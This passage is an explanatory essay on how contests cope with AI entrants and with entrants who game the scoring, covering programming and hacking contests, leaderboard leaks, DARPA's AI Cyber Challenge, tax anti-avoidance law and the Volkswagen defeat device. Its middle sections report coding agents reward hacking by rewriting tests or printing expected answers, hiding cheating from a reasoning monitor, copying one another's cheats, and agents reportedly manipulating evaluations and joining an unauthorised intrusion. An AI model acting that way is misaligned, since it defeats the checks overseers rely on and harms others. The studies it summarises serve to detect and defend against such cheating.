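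That plan failed in the 73rd Grand Contest, when an AI solved the third problem. In *About the AI Usage in AGC073*, the series' administrator, maroonrk, apologised for being overconfident. Maroonrk had tested the problems on GPT-5 Pro without success until reaching the query limit. Apparently the problem could be solved only with AI on paid plans, which made the contest unfair as well as too easy. The results still counted towards ratings because the rules had allowed AI, and cancelling them would have meant imposing a rule retroactively.

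In October 2025 AtCoder extended the ban to the Grand Contest. Contestants in all three series may now use AI only to translate the problem, with a prescribed prompt. AtCoder had previously allowed AI code completion too, but could not draw a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable suggestions, according to its *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC Due to Technological Advancement* (2025). It relies largely on contestants' honesty to enforce the rules, but threatens to block groups of offenders and take legal action.

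AtCoder's heuristic contests, which reward the best approximate solution to a problem too hard to solve exactly, stayed open to AI for longer. Contestants could ask a chatbot for ideas and code, but were not allowed to automate the cycle of running a program and improving it. According to AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026), by July 2026 some ordinary chat services had started running and improving programs unprompted when given a normal request. Contestants could now break the rule without knowing it.

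AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) announced a ban on conversational AI in short heuristic contests from 29 August. AtCoder plans to split long contests into a Human Only Division and a With AI Division. It doesn't want to keep tightening the rules each time models improve, and is considering an official AI service with the same credit limit for everyone. That would also stop contestants from buying an advantage with a more expensive subscription.

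### Hacking contests after AI agents

In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), teams attack deliberately vulnerable programs to find hidden flags like the one at kernelCTF. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analyses six years of picoCTF, a large contest that Carnegie Mellon University runs for students and other learners.

| | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6–50 | 71% | 88% | 81% | 100% |
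| Points separating 1st place from 50th | 5,150 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Teams ranked 6–50 that finished within 24 hours | 0% | 6% | 0% | 18% |

The median time until a team first solved a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. The top 50 teams all had full marks, so only speed separated them. The researchers couldn't see who used AI, but AI use is the most likely explanation for the faster solutions. Leaked answers are a less likely one, because they usually spread late and among weaker teams, and these solutions came within minutes of the start.

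Some contestants plainly weren't supervising their agents. Several agents found made-up flags on websites and submitted them without checking. Their owners then wrote to the organisers to contest their disqualification or ask for the websites' removal.

RITSEC, a student security club, banned AI from solving challenges at its 2026 contest and tried hard to enforce the ban. One of the organisers explains the methods in *ritsec 2026* (2026):

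- Some challenges would take a skilled person 20 to 30 minutes but an AI almost no time. A fast solution led the organisers to look more closely at the team.
- Teams had to submit each flag as soon as they found it, so they couldn't explain a burst of submissions by saying they had saved them up.
- Organisers asked suspects to explain their solutions. Honest teams did so enthusiastically, while many others sent text that an AI had obviously written.
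- When a model can't find a flag, it often invents a plausible one. Submitting such a guess led to immediate disqualification, and this accounted for most of the cases.

RITSEC disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams. About 20 appealed and one succeeded. The organisers had checked only the top of the table, so the true number of offenders was probably higher. Of the world's 50 top-ranked teams, 36 took part, and RITSEC disqualified 28 of them. The organiser doubted that the same detection methods would still work in six months or a year. They mostly catch carelessness, since an agent that checks its flags and waits half an hour would pass the first and last tests.

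Organisers of BYUCTF, another university contest, had to ban 65 teams to get ten clean ones for the leaderboard, according to *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026). In most cases, they banned a whole team for what one member had done.

LakeCTF, run by students at the Swiss university EPFL, also bans all generative AI but doesn't try to enforce the ban. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* argues that a total ban is at least easy to understand, and that allowing only free or non-agentic models wouldn't work for long because those will improve too. It points out that contests already trust teams not to share flags. That trust is easier to justify at LakeCTF's final, where ten teams compete in one place.

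### Separate divisions

A human division that offers recognition but no prizes gives people less reason to cheat. UMassCTF (2026) set the same challenges in two divisions and kept all its prizes for the one that allowed AI agents. In the other, called "Old Fashioned", teams could ask a chatbot questions but promised not to give it a whole challenge. KalmarCTF similarly let teams declare themselves mostly free of AI and appear on an extra scoreboard, which carried no prizes.

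Separation is easier when the machines enter openly. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), AI systems attempted the same 12 problems as the students but in their own track. OpenAI's system solved all 12, one more than the best human team, according to a company statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Google DeepMind's system solved 10. The AI companies could compare their systems with the students, and a student team still became world champion. In August 2026, the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) also ranked AI models separately from students, in its *AI Model Track* (2026).

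A machine division can also remove differences in spending. The ICPC Caribbean (2025) contest for AI competitors required every team to use the same base model, with no human help during the run. The results depend more on how well each team built its system than on which model it could afford. A separate machine division doesn't stop someone from secretly using AI in the human division, so a contest with valuable prizes for humans still needs supervision.

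### Removing the ranking

Advent of Code publishes small programming puzzles every December. Its creator, Eric Wastl, removed the global leaderboard in 2025 after ten years. He explains that people took it too seriously, that some attacked the site's servers, and that others wrongly concluded from their slow times that they were bad programmers. He doesn't list AI among the reasons, although in 2023 he asked people not to use it to get onto the leaderboard.

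More than 220,000 users still solved at least half of the first puzzle (Advent of Code, 2025). This figure can't show whether removing the ranking put anyone off, but the event clearly didn't depend on it. People can still race on private leaderboards, where the members know one another and set their own rules about AI. Wastl advises against using AI at all, since the point is for people to practise.

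### Sixty entries working for one winner

Even a contest meant for programs has to decide what counts as one contestant. In 2004 Graham Kendall, a computer scientist at the University of Nottingham, organised a new version of a tournament in which programs play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two programs each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move, won the original tournaments around 1980.

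A team from the University of Southampton submitted 60 of the 223 entries. Each of these began with a prearranged sequence of five to ten moves to identify itself. When two Southampton programs recognised each other, one cooperated for the rest of the match while the other defected and collected 5 points a round. The cooperating programs defected against all other entries to keep rivals' scores down. Southampton took the top three places, and many of its other entries finished near the bottom.

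In a 200-round match, ignoring the opening moves, a chosen winner gets 1,000 points from a helper. Tit for tat loses the first round against the same helper and then gets 1 point a round, for a total of 199. Each helper therefore gives the winner a lead of about 800 points over tit for tat. The rules allowed multiple entries, so this exploit was legal, much like Eurisko's 101-person crews.

A limit of one entry per person would have stopped the team from doing this openly, and Kendall's follow-up contest in 2005 included a category with that limit. But 60 friends could still cooperate, or one person could use 60 names, as Ann used two in the combinatorial auction. Apart from AI use, the most common cheating that BYUCTF's organisers found was registering a second team to get around a limit on guesses.

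Organisers could also score each team by the average of its entries. When a helper sacrifices itself, the pair gets 5 + 0 = 5 points a round, compared with 3 + 3 = 6 if both cooperate, so the sacrifice lowers the team's average in matches between its own entries. Helpers might still benefit the team by hurting outsiders, and the organiser has to know which entries belong together. Testing every program against opponents chosen by the organiser removes the helpers, but then the contest no longer shows how well a program copes with other people's entries.

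### Choosing by purpose

A contest that measures people needs to supervise them, or at least make cheating pointless. Kearns and colleagues doubt that a large online contest can keep AI out, and expect serious comparisons to move to classrooms, clubs and local events. Supervised contests are much smaller, however. picoCTF had 2,978 teams in 2026, while LakeCTF's final had ten. The smaller size seems acceptable for a job interview or a national title, but a beginners' contest would lose most of its entrants.

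If the aim is enjoyment, an honour system may be enough. About 80% of players who gave feedback on the 2026 Ph0wn contest had no grudge against AI, according to *CTFs and AI* (2026), although people who had already given up on such contests wouldn't have been there to answer. One experienced player argues in *the ctf scene is dead* that beginners also need a ladder to climb, and that a scoreboard full of AI pushes them to use it before they have learned the basics. A human scoreboard without prizes would give them that ladder at little cost.

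When an organiser mainly wants a problem solved, excluding machines throws away good answers. Admitting them also makes sense when employers want to know how well people work with AI. In Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark contest, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, but the best human team beat the best AI team, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). Strong teams were the most likely to bring agents, so the rankings don't show how much the agents helped.

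Open admission can turn a contest into a test of who spends the most on AI. The security company OtterSec has put up $100,000 for formats that avoid this. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Michael Debono (2026) thinks the problem is challenges that a team either solves or doesn't, because everyone with a good enough model gets the same score. He tried a shooting game in which teams wrote their own cheats and bots and played against each other. He found that the results reflected each team's effort well, but he doesn't yet know how to do the same for web security or cryptography.

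## How should a contest score entrants that will search for flaws in the scoring?

Organizers of a contest that admits machines have to expect them to look for weaknesses in the scoring as well as answers to the problems. Telling entrants their scores creates one such weakness, even if the scoring system has no bugs and nobody breaks into it.

### How a leaderboard leaks its answers

Machine-learning contests, such as those on Kaggle, usually publish the test questions but hide the correct answers. The hidden data are called the holdout set. Each entrant submits a list of answers, and a public leaderboard shows how many are correct.

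Suppose a contest has 4,000 yes-or-no questions. An entrant submits a list of answers, changes the first one and submits again. Whether the score rises or falls shows which answer is right. By repeating this for each question, an entrant with no skill can learn every answer in about 4,000 entries.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that gets results sooner:

1. Submit k lists of random answers and note their scores.
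2. Throw away every list that scored below 50%.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of the remaining lists give.
4. Submit the combined list.

With 4,000 questions, luck moves a random list's score about 0.6 percentage points away from 50% on average, so the surviving lists are right about 50.6% of the time. A majority vote among many of them does much better than any single list. By a standard approximation, 100 random lists should give a combined score of about 54%, 400 lists about 57% and 1,000 lists about 61%. Blum and Hardt prove that the gain is at least of order √(k/n), where k is the number of entries and n is the number of questions. This bound doubles with four times as many entries and halves with four times as many questions.

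This gain exists only on the answers the leaderboard uses. In the experiment, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 answers, and the combined list got only about half of the other 8,000 right. Kaggle bases its final ranking on a second hidden set like this, so the attack would not win a prize there. It would still make the public leaderboard wrong, which is another example of Goodhart's law. Honest entrants can do a mild version of the attack by accident when they keep whichever changes happen to raise their score.

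Kaggle also limited how often people could submit and rounded scores to five decimal places. Rounding that finely doesn't stop the attack, which works as long as the published scores are accurate to within 1/√n, or about 0.016 for 4,000 questions.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it is a clear improvement. For one entrant, the Ladder works like this:

1. The organiser chooses a step size η, say one percentage point.
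2. The leaderboard shows the score of the first entry, rounded to the nearest step.
3. The organiser scores each later entry privately. If it beats the displayed score by more than η, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded in the same way.
4. Otherwise the old score stays, and the entrant learns only that the entry was not a clear improvement.

If an entrant's displayed score is 70%, an entry that scores 70.6% leaves it at 70%, and one that scores 71.3% raises it to 71%.

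The proof that this works counts what an entrant could learn. With one-point steps, the displayed score can rise only about 100 times, and every other response is the same "no change". There are therefore relatively few possible histories of feedback, and so relatively few entries that the feedback could lead an entrant to submit. The organiser only has to make sure that none of those entries is likely to get a very lucky score. With a well-chosen step size, the error in the displayed best score is, with high probability, at most of order

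(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

With 4,000 questions, going from 10 entries to 1,000 multiplies this bound by about 1.1, while the gain from random lists on an ordinary leaderboard grows tenfold. But the bound is a better guide to how the error grows than to its size. For 1,000 entries it is about 16 points, which is more than the 11 points that random lists gain on the ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below order √(log k / n), which is lower than this bound, so there may be room for improvement.

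For a contest of this size, their experiments are more persuasive. They used a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size by requiring a new entry to beat the old one by more than one standard error of the difference between them. Under the random-list attack, the displayed score was off by no more than chance would explain. They then rescored 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle contest with 200 teams. A few neighbours in the top ten swapped places, and the differences were not statistically significant. Honest entrants would have lost little, although that contest had little overfitting for the Ladder to prevent.

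The Ladder records each entrant's best score, so the organizer must know which accounts belong to the same entrant. Because the self-adjusting version shows an account's first score almost exactly, someone with 1,000 accounts could carry out the original attack by sending one random list from each. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), keeping the error below ε against someone with M accounts requires a number of test questions roughly proportional to M/ε³, so ten accounts require about ten times as many questions as one.

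Blum and Hardt suggest a variant that keeps a record for each place on the leaderboard. An entry has to clearly beat the score in a given place to take it, whoever sent it. Organizers then don't need to check identities, but an honest newcomer whose score is close to someone else's presumably gets less feedback.

### A contest built for machines

Yes-or-no questions are easy to score because the organiser has the right answers. Software repairs are harder because they can be right or wrong in many ways. The AI Cyber Challenge had to score such repairs. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 as a contest for automatic systems that find and fix security flaws. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, including curl, and teams could not touch their systems once a round had started.

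The organisers of AIxCC expected teams to study the scoring. DARPA (2023) published a draft and asked for comments. The *ASC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024), the rulebook for the semifinal, lists among its aims that teams should work on improving their systems, not on "the analysis or defeat of the scoring algorithm". During the semifinal, a system could learn whether its patch applied and compiled, but not whether it fixed the flaw.

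DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) came out in March of that year. In the final, a system could earn points in four ways on each program:

- up to 2 points for a proof, meaning an input that reliably crashes the program
- up to 6 points for a patch that compiles, passes the program's tests and stops the crash
- up to 1 point for judging correctly whether a flaw report sent by the organisers was real
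- up to 7 points for linking the proof, patch and report that belong to the same flaw, with the points turning negative if a link was wrong.

The first three lost value steadily, falling to half by the deadline, which rewarded speed. To discourage guessing, the contest multiplied each system's total by a number that depended on the share of its submissions that were accurate.

DARPA revised the guide in June, less than three weeks before the scored round. The table shows how the rules changed over the three versions.

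| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, March 2025 | Final, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy multiplier | Falls with the number of rejected submissions | 1 − (1 − r)² | 1 − (1 − r)⁴ |
| Second proof of the same flaw | Lowers accuracy | Lowers accuracy | No effect on accuracy, but only the last proof scores |
| Patch without a proof from the same team | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Crashes a patch must stop | Those in the organisers' private tests | All those found by any team or the organisers | The same |
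| Patch that edits the tests | Covered only by a general ban on malicious patches | The same | Scores nothing and lowers accuracy |

The June formula penalizes inaccuracy much less. A system with half its submissions wrong kept 75% of its points under the March rule and 94% under the June one. This can make guessing worthwhile. Suppose a system has five accurate submissions worth 20 points and could also send ten speculative patches, one of which will work and earn 5 points. Its accuracy would fall to 6 out of 15, or 40%. Its score would fall to 0.64 × 25 = 16 points under the March rule but rise to 0.87 × 25 = 21.8 under the June rule. If it had to send twenty speculative patches to get one that worked, the June rule would leave it with 16.7 points, less than the 20 it would have without guessing.

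*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest based on its data and the finalists' code, explains that the organisers wanted to discourage spam without discouraging experiments. That compromise is reasonable when software checks the submissions, but it would suit curl's volunteers less well because they would have had to read the nine bad patches.

The change to duplicate proofs also helped test patches. Two different inputs can crash a program through the same flaw, and a system often can't tell whether it has found one flaw or two. Under the June rule, it could submit both inputs without lowering its accuracy. Every valid proof then became a test for all the teams' patches, because a patch had to stop every known crash from that flaw. A team could not fit its patch to these tests, since its rivals were writing many of them during the contest. In principle, a team could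 have submitted awkward extra proofs just to break rivals' patches, but its own patch would have had to pass them too, and later proofs earned fewer points.

### The 2025 results

The final ran for about 143 hours without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues counted 25.

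| Team | Score | Points lost for inaccuracy | Patches that were accurate | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 0.4 | 83.8% | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 0.6 | 79.2% | $3 million |
| Theori | 210.7 | 16.3 | 31.7% | $1.5 million |

Without the accuracy penalty, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits to second place by about seven points and won twice as much money. Most of Theori's bad patches came in bursts on one or two programs. Zhang and colleagues think this was probably a side effect of generating patches in parallel without removing duplicates.

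Team Atlanta led by a wide margin in large part because its system kept scoring to the end, while the Trail of Bits and Theori systems stopped working partway through. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that only applied standard techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which team had the best ideas, though reliability matters in a tool meant to run unattended.

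### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

To test how reliable automatic checks were, Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler patching agents, both using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They tested the patches automatically, then had two people review each one that passed. The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 from one agent (38%) and 26 of 57 from the other (46%).

Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom and left the cause in place. For example, when a program got stuck in an endless loop, an agent would sometimes just cap the number of repetitions. Other patches stopped the crash but changed what the program did, so that it produced, for instance, the wrong colours at the edges of an image.

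These agents showed no sign of trying to cheat. But a test that accepts an honest mistake will also accept a deliberate one, and an entrant that searches for whatever passes will find such mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, and although newer models probably make fewer honest mistakes, that doesn't make the tests better at catching deliberate ones.

### Agents that cheat automatic graders

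Reward hacking is when an AI system earns a passing score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites several studies from 2025 and 2026 in which coding agents did this. Some wrote code that simply printed the answer a test expected. Others rewrote the test files or exploited the grading program.

Punishing the cheating an organiser can see may make the rest harder to find. In a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which Vaid summarises, a monitor read agents' written reasoning and caught them cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward in training, heavily trained agents went on cheating but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning.

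Agents can also work together against a grader. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations organised efforts to manipulate those evaluations, and that hundreds of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into another company's systems.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid tested whether agents learn to cheat from one another, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, so any agent that passed it had cheated. This design is useful for auditing a grader because it identifies cheating without anyone having to guess an agent's intentions.

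When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file showing what teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and were not given the sentence.

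Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat only partly deterred copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and let through only one cheat in 172, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the file, nearly always labelled "rejected", then cheated. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

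Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copied cheats. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why they copied accepted cheats more often than rejected ones. They may also copy cheats because the file shows them how to pass a test that they can't pass honestly, and a rejected cheat shows this as well as an accepted one. If the second explanation is even partly right, an organiser should remove a cheat from view instead of leaving it up with a label.

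Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Some countermeasures did better than rejection. In a team experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after an honest teammate posted a warning about the faulty test, and 2 did after a second warning. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated after reading one. Starting afresh also helped. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, while new agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39%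 of the time. The rate was 32% for agents whose first problem came with an empty file.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary contest, because the agents had no honest way to pass and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Many of the results also come from a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Choosing a different model may therefore help, but Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

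### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Answers fitted to tests the entrant can see | Faults that no test covers |
| Limited feedback | Working out hidden answers from scores | Entrants with many accounts |
| Isolated grader | Changes to the tests or the scoring program | Answers that exploit a faulty test |
| Checks after the event | Wrong answers that pass automatic tests | Cheats that other entrants have already copied |
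| Prizes held back until an audit | Cheats that would come to light after payment | Cheats that the audit doesn't find |

Hidden tests work best with limited feedback, because each score an organiser publishes reveals a little about the tests. Limiting feedback also hurts honest entrants, who use it to improve. In the final, DARPA let systems resubmit without penalty after failing a program's ordinary tests, since developers do that all the time. It withheld the most important result, whether a patch stopped every known crash, until the deadline had passed.

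An isolated grader runs where entrants can't reach it. The AI Cyber Challenge came close to this by restricting systems' internet access and having them send patches and proofs to a separate scoring service. Isolation helps against agents that rewrite test files, but it wouldn't have helped in Vaid's experiments, where the test itself was wrong.

Human checks catch the most, but they are slow. Zhang and colleagues spent two person-weeks reviewing the two simple agents' patches. An organiser can avoid much of this work by auditing only the entries about to win money, since a cheat that doesn't win gets no prize.

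This works only if the money is still there to withhold. Suppose cheating raises an entrant's chance of a $100,000 prize from 10% to 60%, and an audit catches a cheat with probability a. If the organiser pays at once and can't get the money back, cheating is worth $60,000 on average and honest play $10,000, however good the audit is. If the organiser waits for the audit, cheating pays only when

0.6 × (1 − a) > 0.1

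which means when the audit catches fewer than 83% of cheats. An audit that relied only on automatic tests would probably fall short of that, judging by how many wrong patches passed them.

DARPA's timetable left time for such checks. The guide scheduled the scored round to open on 26 June 2025, with audits and human review to follow, and DARPA announced the winners on 8 August. A contest should also finish its audit before publishing any winning entries, because other agents could otherwise copy a cheat that the scoring had accepted.

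## Do precise rules or broad standards hold up better?

An organiser who audits winning entries before paying needs grounds to reject one that passed every test. Precise rules alone may not provide any, which was the *Traveller* referees' problem in 1981. A standard such as "entries must solve the problem in good faith" does, but entrants then can't be sure in advance what will count as good faith. Lawyers have argued about this trade-off for much longer than contest organisers have, mostly over driving, pollution and tax.

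### What each kind of law costs

A speed limit of 55 mph is a rule set in advance, while "drive reasonably" is a standard that a court applies afterwards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats this difference in timing as separate from how detailed the law is, since a rule can be very simple and a standard can involve a dozen factors.

A rule costs more to write, because somebody has to study the problem in advance. A standard costs more each time it matters, because people have to guess what a court would decide and the court then has to decide it. Suppose a rule costs $1 million to write and $10 per use, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $100 per use (invented figures). After n uses the rule is cheaper if

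1,000,000 + 10n < 100,000 + 100n

which means after more than 10,000 uses. This is why speed limits make sense as rules, while the law of negligence, which covers accidents that rarely happen the same way twice, makes sense as a standard. Standards also become more precise with age, because each decided case tells people how courts will treat the next one like it.

### Rare cases don't stay rare

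Kaplow's comparison takes as given how often a law will be applied. The tax scholar David Weisbach argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that taxpayers change that frequency. People who write tax rules concentrate on common transactions and get some unusual ones wrong. These errors matter because advisers look for transactions that the rules tax too lightly, and their clients switch to them, so the unusual transactions become common.

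Suppose five companies a year make an unusual kind of deal, and a flaw in the rules saves each of them $1 million. The government loses $5 million, which may be less than a fix would cost. Once advisers notice the flaw, 2,000 companies rearrange their ordinary deals to look like the unusual one, and the loss grows to $2 billion. The legislature then writes a patch, which mishandles other unusual deals.

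Weisbach proposes adding a standard on top of the rules that lets the authorities disregard a transaction that fits the words of a rule but defeats its purpose. Ordinary taxpayers can still rely on the rules, and the rules can be shorter because they no longer have to anticipate every strange arrangement. The standard makes loopholes worth less, since a court may undo the benefit, but it doesn't make them rarer or harder for a program to find.

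### A company bought for its losses

Canada's general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), in place since 1988, is a standard despite its name. The Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) shows how it works.

A Canadian company can carry a loss forward for up to 20 years and deduct it from later profits. Profitable businesses would therefore like to buy failed companies for their losses. Section 111(5) of the Income Tax Act prevents this by cancelling the deduction when someone acquires control of a company, unless the company continues the same or a similar business. Courts read "control" as owning enough shares to elect a majority of the board.

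Forbes Medi-Tech, a struggling drug research company, had about $90 million in unused losses and other tax credits. In 2008 it made an agreement with Matco, a venture capital firm.

1. Forbes moved its assets and debts into a new parent company, leaving a shell that owned little except the tax losses.
2. Matco bought a debenture, a kind of loan, that it could convert into all of the parent's non-voting shares in the shell and some of its voting shares, but not enough for a majority.
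3. The contract stopped the shell and its parent from doing much without Matco's consent, and guaranteed the parent a minimum sum for its remaining shares.
4. Matco found an investment manager, Deans Knight, which used the shell to raise money from the public and invest it. The shell took the manager's name and claimed nearly $65 million of the old losses and credits against its new income.

Matco never held a majority of the votes, so section 111(5) did not apply. Under the GAAR, a court asks whether there was a tax benefit, whether the taxpayer arranged the transaction mainly to get it, and whether the result defeats the purpose of the provisions involved. The Tax Court answered yes to the first two questions and no to the third. The Federal Court of Appeal disagreed on the third, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld its decision by seven to one. The majority found that section 111(5)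 exists to stop outsiders from buying a company to use its losses in an unrelated business, and that Matco had obtained the "functional equivalent" of control for that purpose.

The majority defended counting shares, even though control can take other forms, because a share count is a clear benchmark that gives certainty to the many deals that have nothing to do with tax. This is close to Weisbach's division of labour.

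Justice Côté, dissenting, thought Parliament chose the share test knowing that people can dominate a company without a majority of its votes. In her view, a gap that easy to foresee is probably deliberate, and closing it case by case invites "unbounded judicial discretion". The argument is good where a legislature has considered a gap and left it open for a reason. It is less convincing for Deans Knight, because the scheme's complications served only to keep Matco just outside the rule.

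### The price of vagueness

*GAAR in 2024 and Beyond* (MacDonald, 2024) reports that almost 500 judicial decisions have considered Canada's general anti-avoidance rule and that the government won about half. The first case didn't reach the Supreme Court until 2005. The 50% figure probably overstates the uncertainty, because the two sides have little reason to litigate a case with an obvious answer. The uncertainty is still large and expensive, and a test that has divided the courts gives limited help to a business that wants to know its tax bill before signing a contract.

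Parliament has since strengthened the rule. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2023), a business lobby whose members benefit from lower taxes, objected that the proposals used "vague, ill-defined concepts" and that the government hadn't explained which past cases would be decided differently under them. The second objection still offers a fair test of any new standard, because if the rule-maker can't name a case that would change, participants are unlikely to predict one.

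The changes, which became law in June 2024, include a penalty of 25% of the avoided tax. Before that, a taxpayer who lost generally had to pay the tax that the scheme had avoided, plus interest. Suppose a scheme saves $10 million, and the government challenges every such scheme and wins half the time. Ignoring interest and legal fees, the scheme used to be worth $5 million on average. With the penalty it is worth

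0.5 × $10 million − 0.5 × $2.5 million = $3.75 million

so it still pays. The government would have to win 80% of the time to bring the value down to zero.

MacDonald objects that the penalty requires no fault and treats a borderline case like a blatant one. That is a drawback, though taxpayers can avoid the penalty by disclosing the transaction. Disclosure may be the more useful half of the reform, because officials can't challenge a scheme they haven't noticed.

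Officials can also misuse a vague law by applying it to people they dislike. Canadian courts guard against this by requiring that the person's abuse of the law be clear. A 2022 government paper floated giving the government the benefit of the doubt when a provision's purpose is uncertain, but the bill left that out.

A standard becomes somewhat less uncertain as courts apply it. In the same newsletter as MacDonald, the tax lawyer Steve Suarez describes a later case in which a buyer took over 99% of the equity in a company whose only asset was its losses, again stopping just short of legal control. The Federal Court of Appeal applied the GAAR again, so an adviser who proposes this kind of scheme today has a good idea of how a court would treat it.

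### The car that recognised its test

Emissions law set a precise limit and a precise test. To sell a car, a manufacturer had to show that the car met the limit in a laboratory, running on rollers at a published schedule of speeds. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* (2015), software in about 482,000 Volkswagen and Audi diesels sold in the United States detected the test and turned the full emission controls on only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

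In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reverse-engineered the software, which compared the distance the car had travelled since starting with the distance it would have travelled in each official test. If the distance no longer matched any test, the car was evidently on a real road, and the software switched to a dirtier mode. The researchers checked about 900 versions of the engine software and found a potential defeat device, the legal term for this kind of cheat, in more than 400. In a Fiat Chrysler car they found what they judged to be a cruder device, which cut back the exhaust treatment about 27 minutes after the engine started, when Europe's 20-minute laboratory test would have ended.

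The discovery was partly luck, because the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, had hoped to show that diesels sold in America were clean, as an example to Europe. In 2014 the ICCT and researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements they had taken with portable analysers from three diesels on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and the other 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied. Regulators asked for an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration used only for tests.

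Both the United States and the European Union already banned defeat devices, so a lack of broad law doesn't explain the scandal. Both also allowed exemptions, for example to protect an engine from damage, and ICCT (2016) found the conditions for an exemption "effectively identical". The difference was that manufacturers in the United States had to list and justify every device that altered the emission controls, so failing to disclose one was itself a violation.

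Europe's exemption, a broad standard with little enforcement, also became a loophole. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the legal limit, and the average was more than six times the limit, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Many manufacturers didn't hide the software responsible and argued that the exemption covered it. Easing the controls is reasonable when a car is straining up a mountain, but some cars did so whenever the weather was cool. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software that fully cleaned the exhaust only between 15 and 33 °C was unlawful if it would reduce the cleaning for most of the year.

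### Testing on real roads

From September 2017, new car models in the EU also had to pass a test on public roads. The car drives through town, countryside and motorway for 90 to 120 minutes with a portable analyser on board, so the traffic, weather and driver vary. The limit for diesels remained 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, but the road test at first allowed 168, to cover measurement error and give manufacturers time to adapt. From 2020, new models had to stay under 114.

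Before the reform, average NOx emissions were more than six times the limit, or at least 480 milligrams per kilometre. In early 2019 ADAC, the German motoring club, reported that diesels approved under the road test emitted 76% less NOx on average than the previous generation. Bad publicity and fines must have contributed to the drop. New technology is a weaker explanation, since some of the Volkswagens rigged to cheat already had the main device needed, which injects urea into the exhaust to break down NOx.

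A little arithmetic shows why the road test is harder to cheat. Suppose a car emits 80 in clean mode and 480 in dirty mode, and its software stays clean whenever the trip might be a test. If f is the share of ordinary driving that looks like a test, average emissions are

80f + 480(1 − f)

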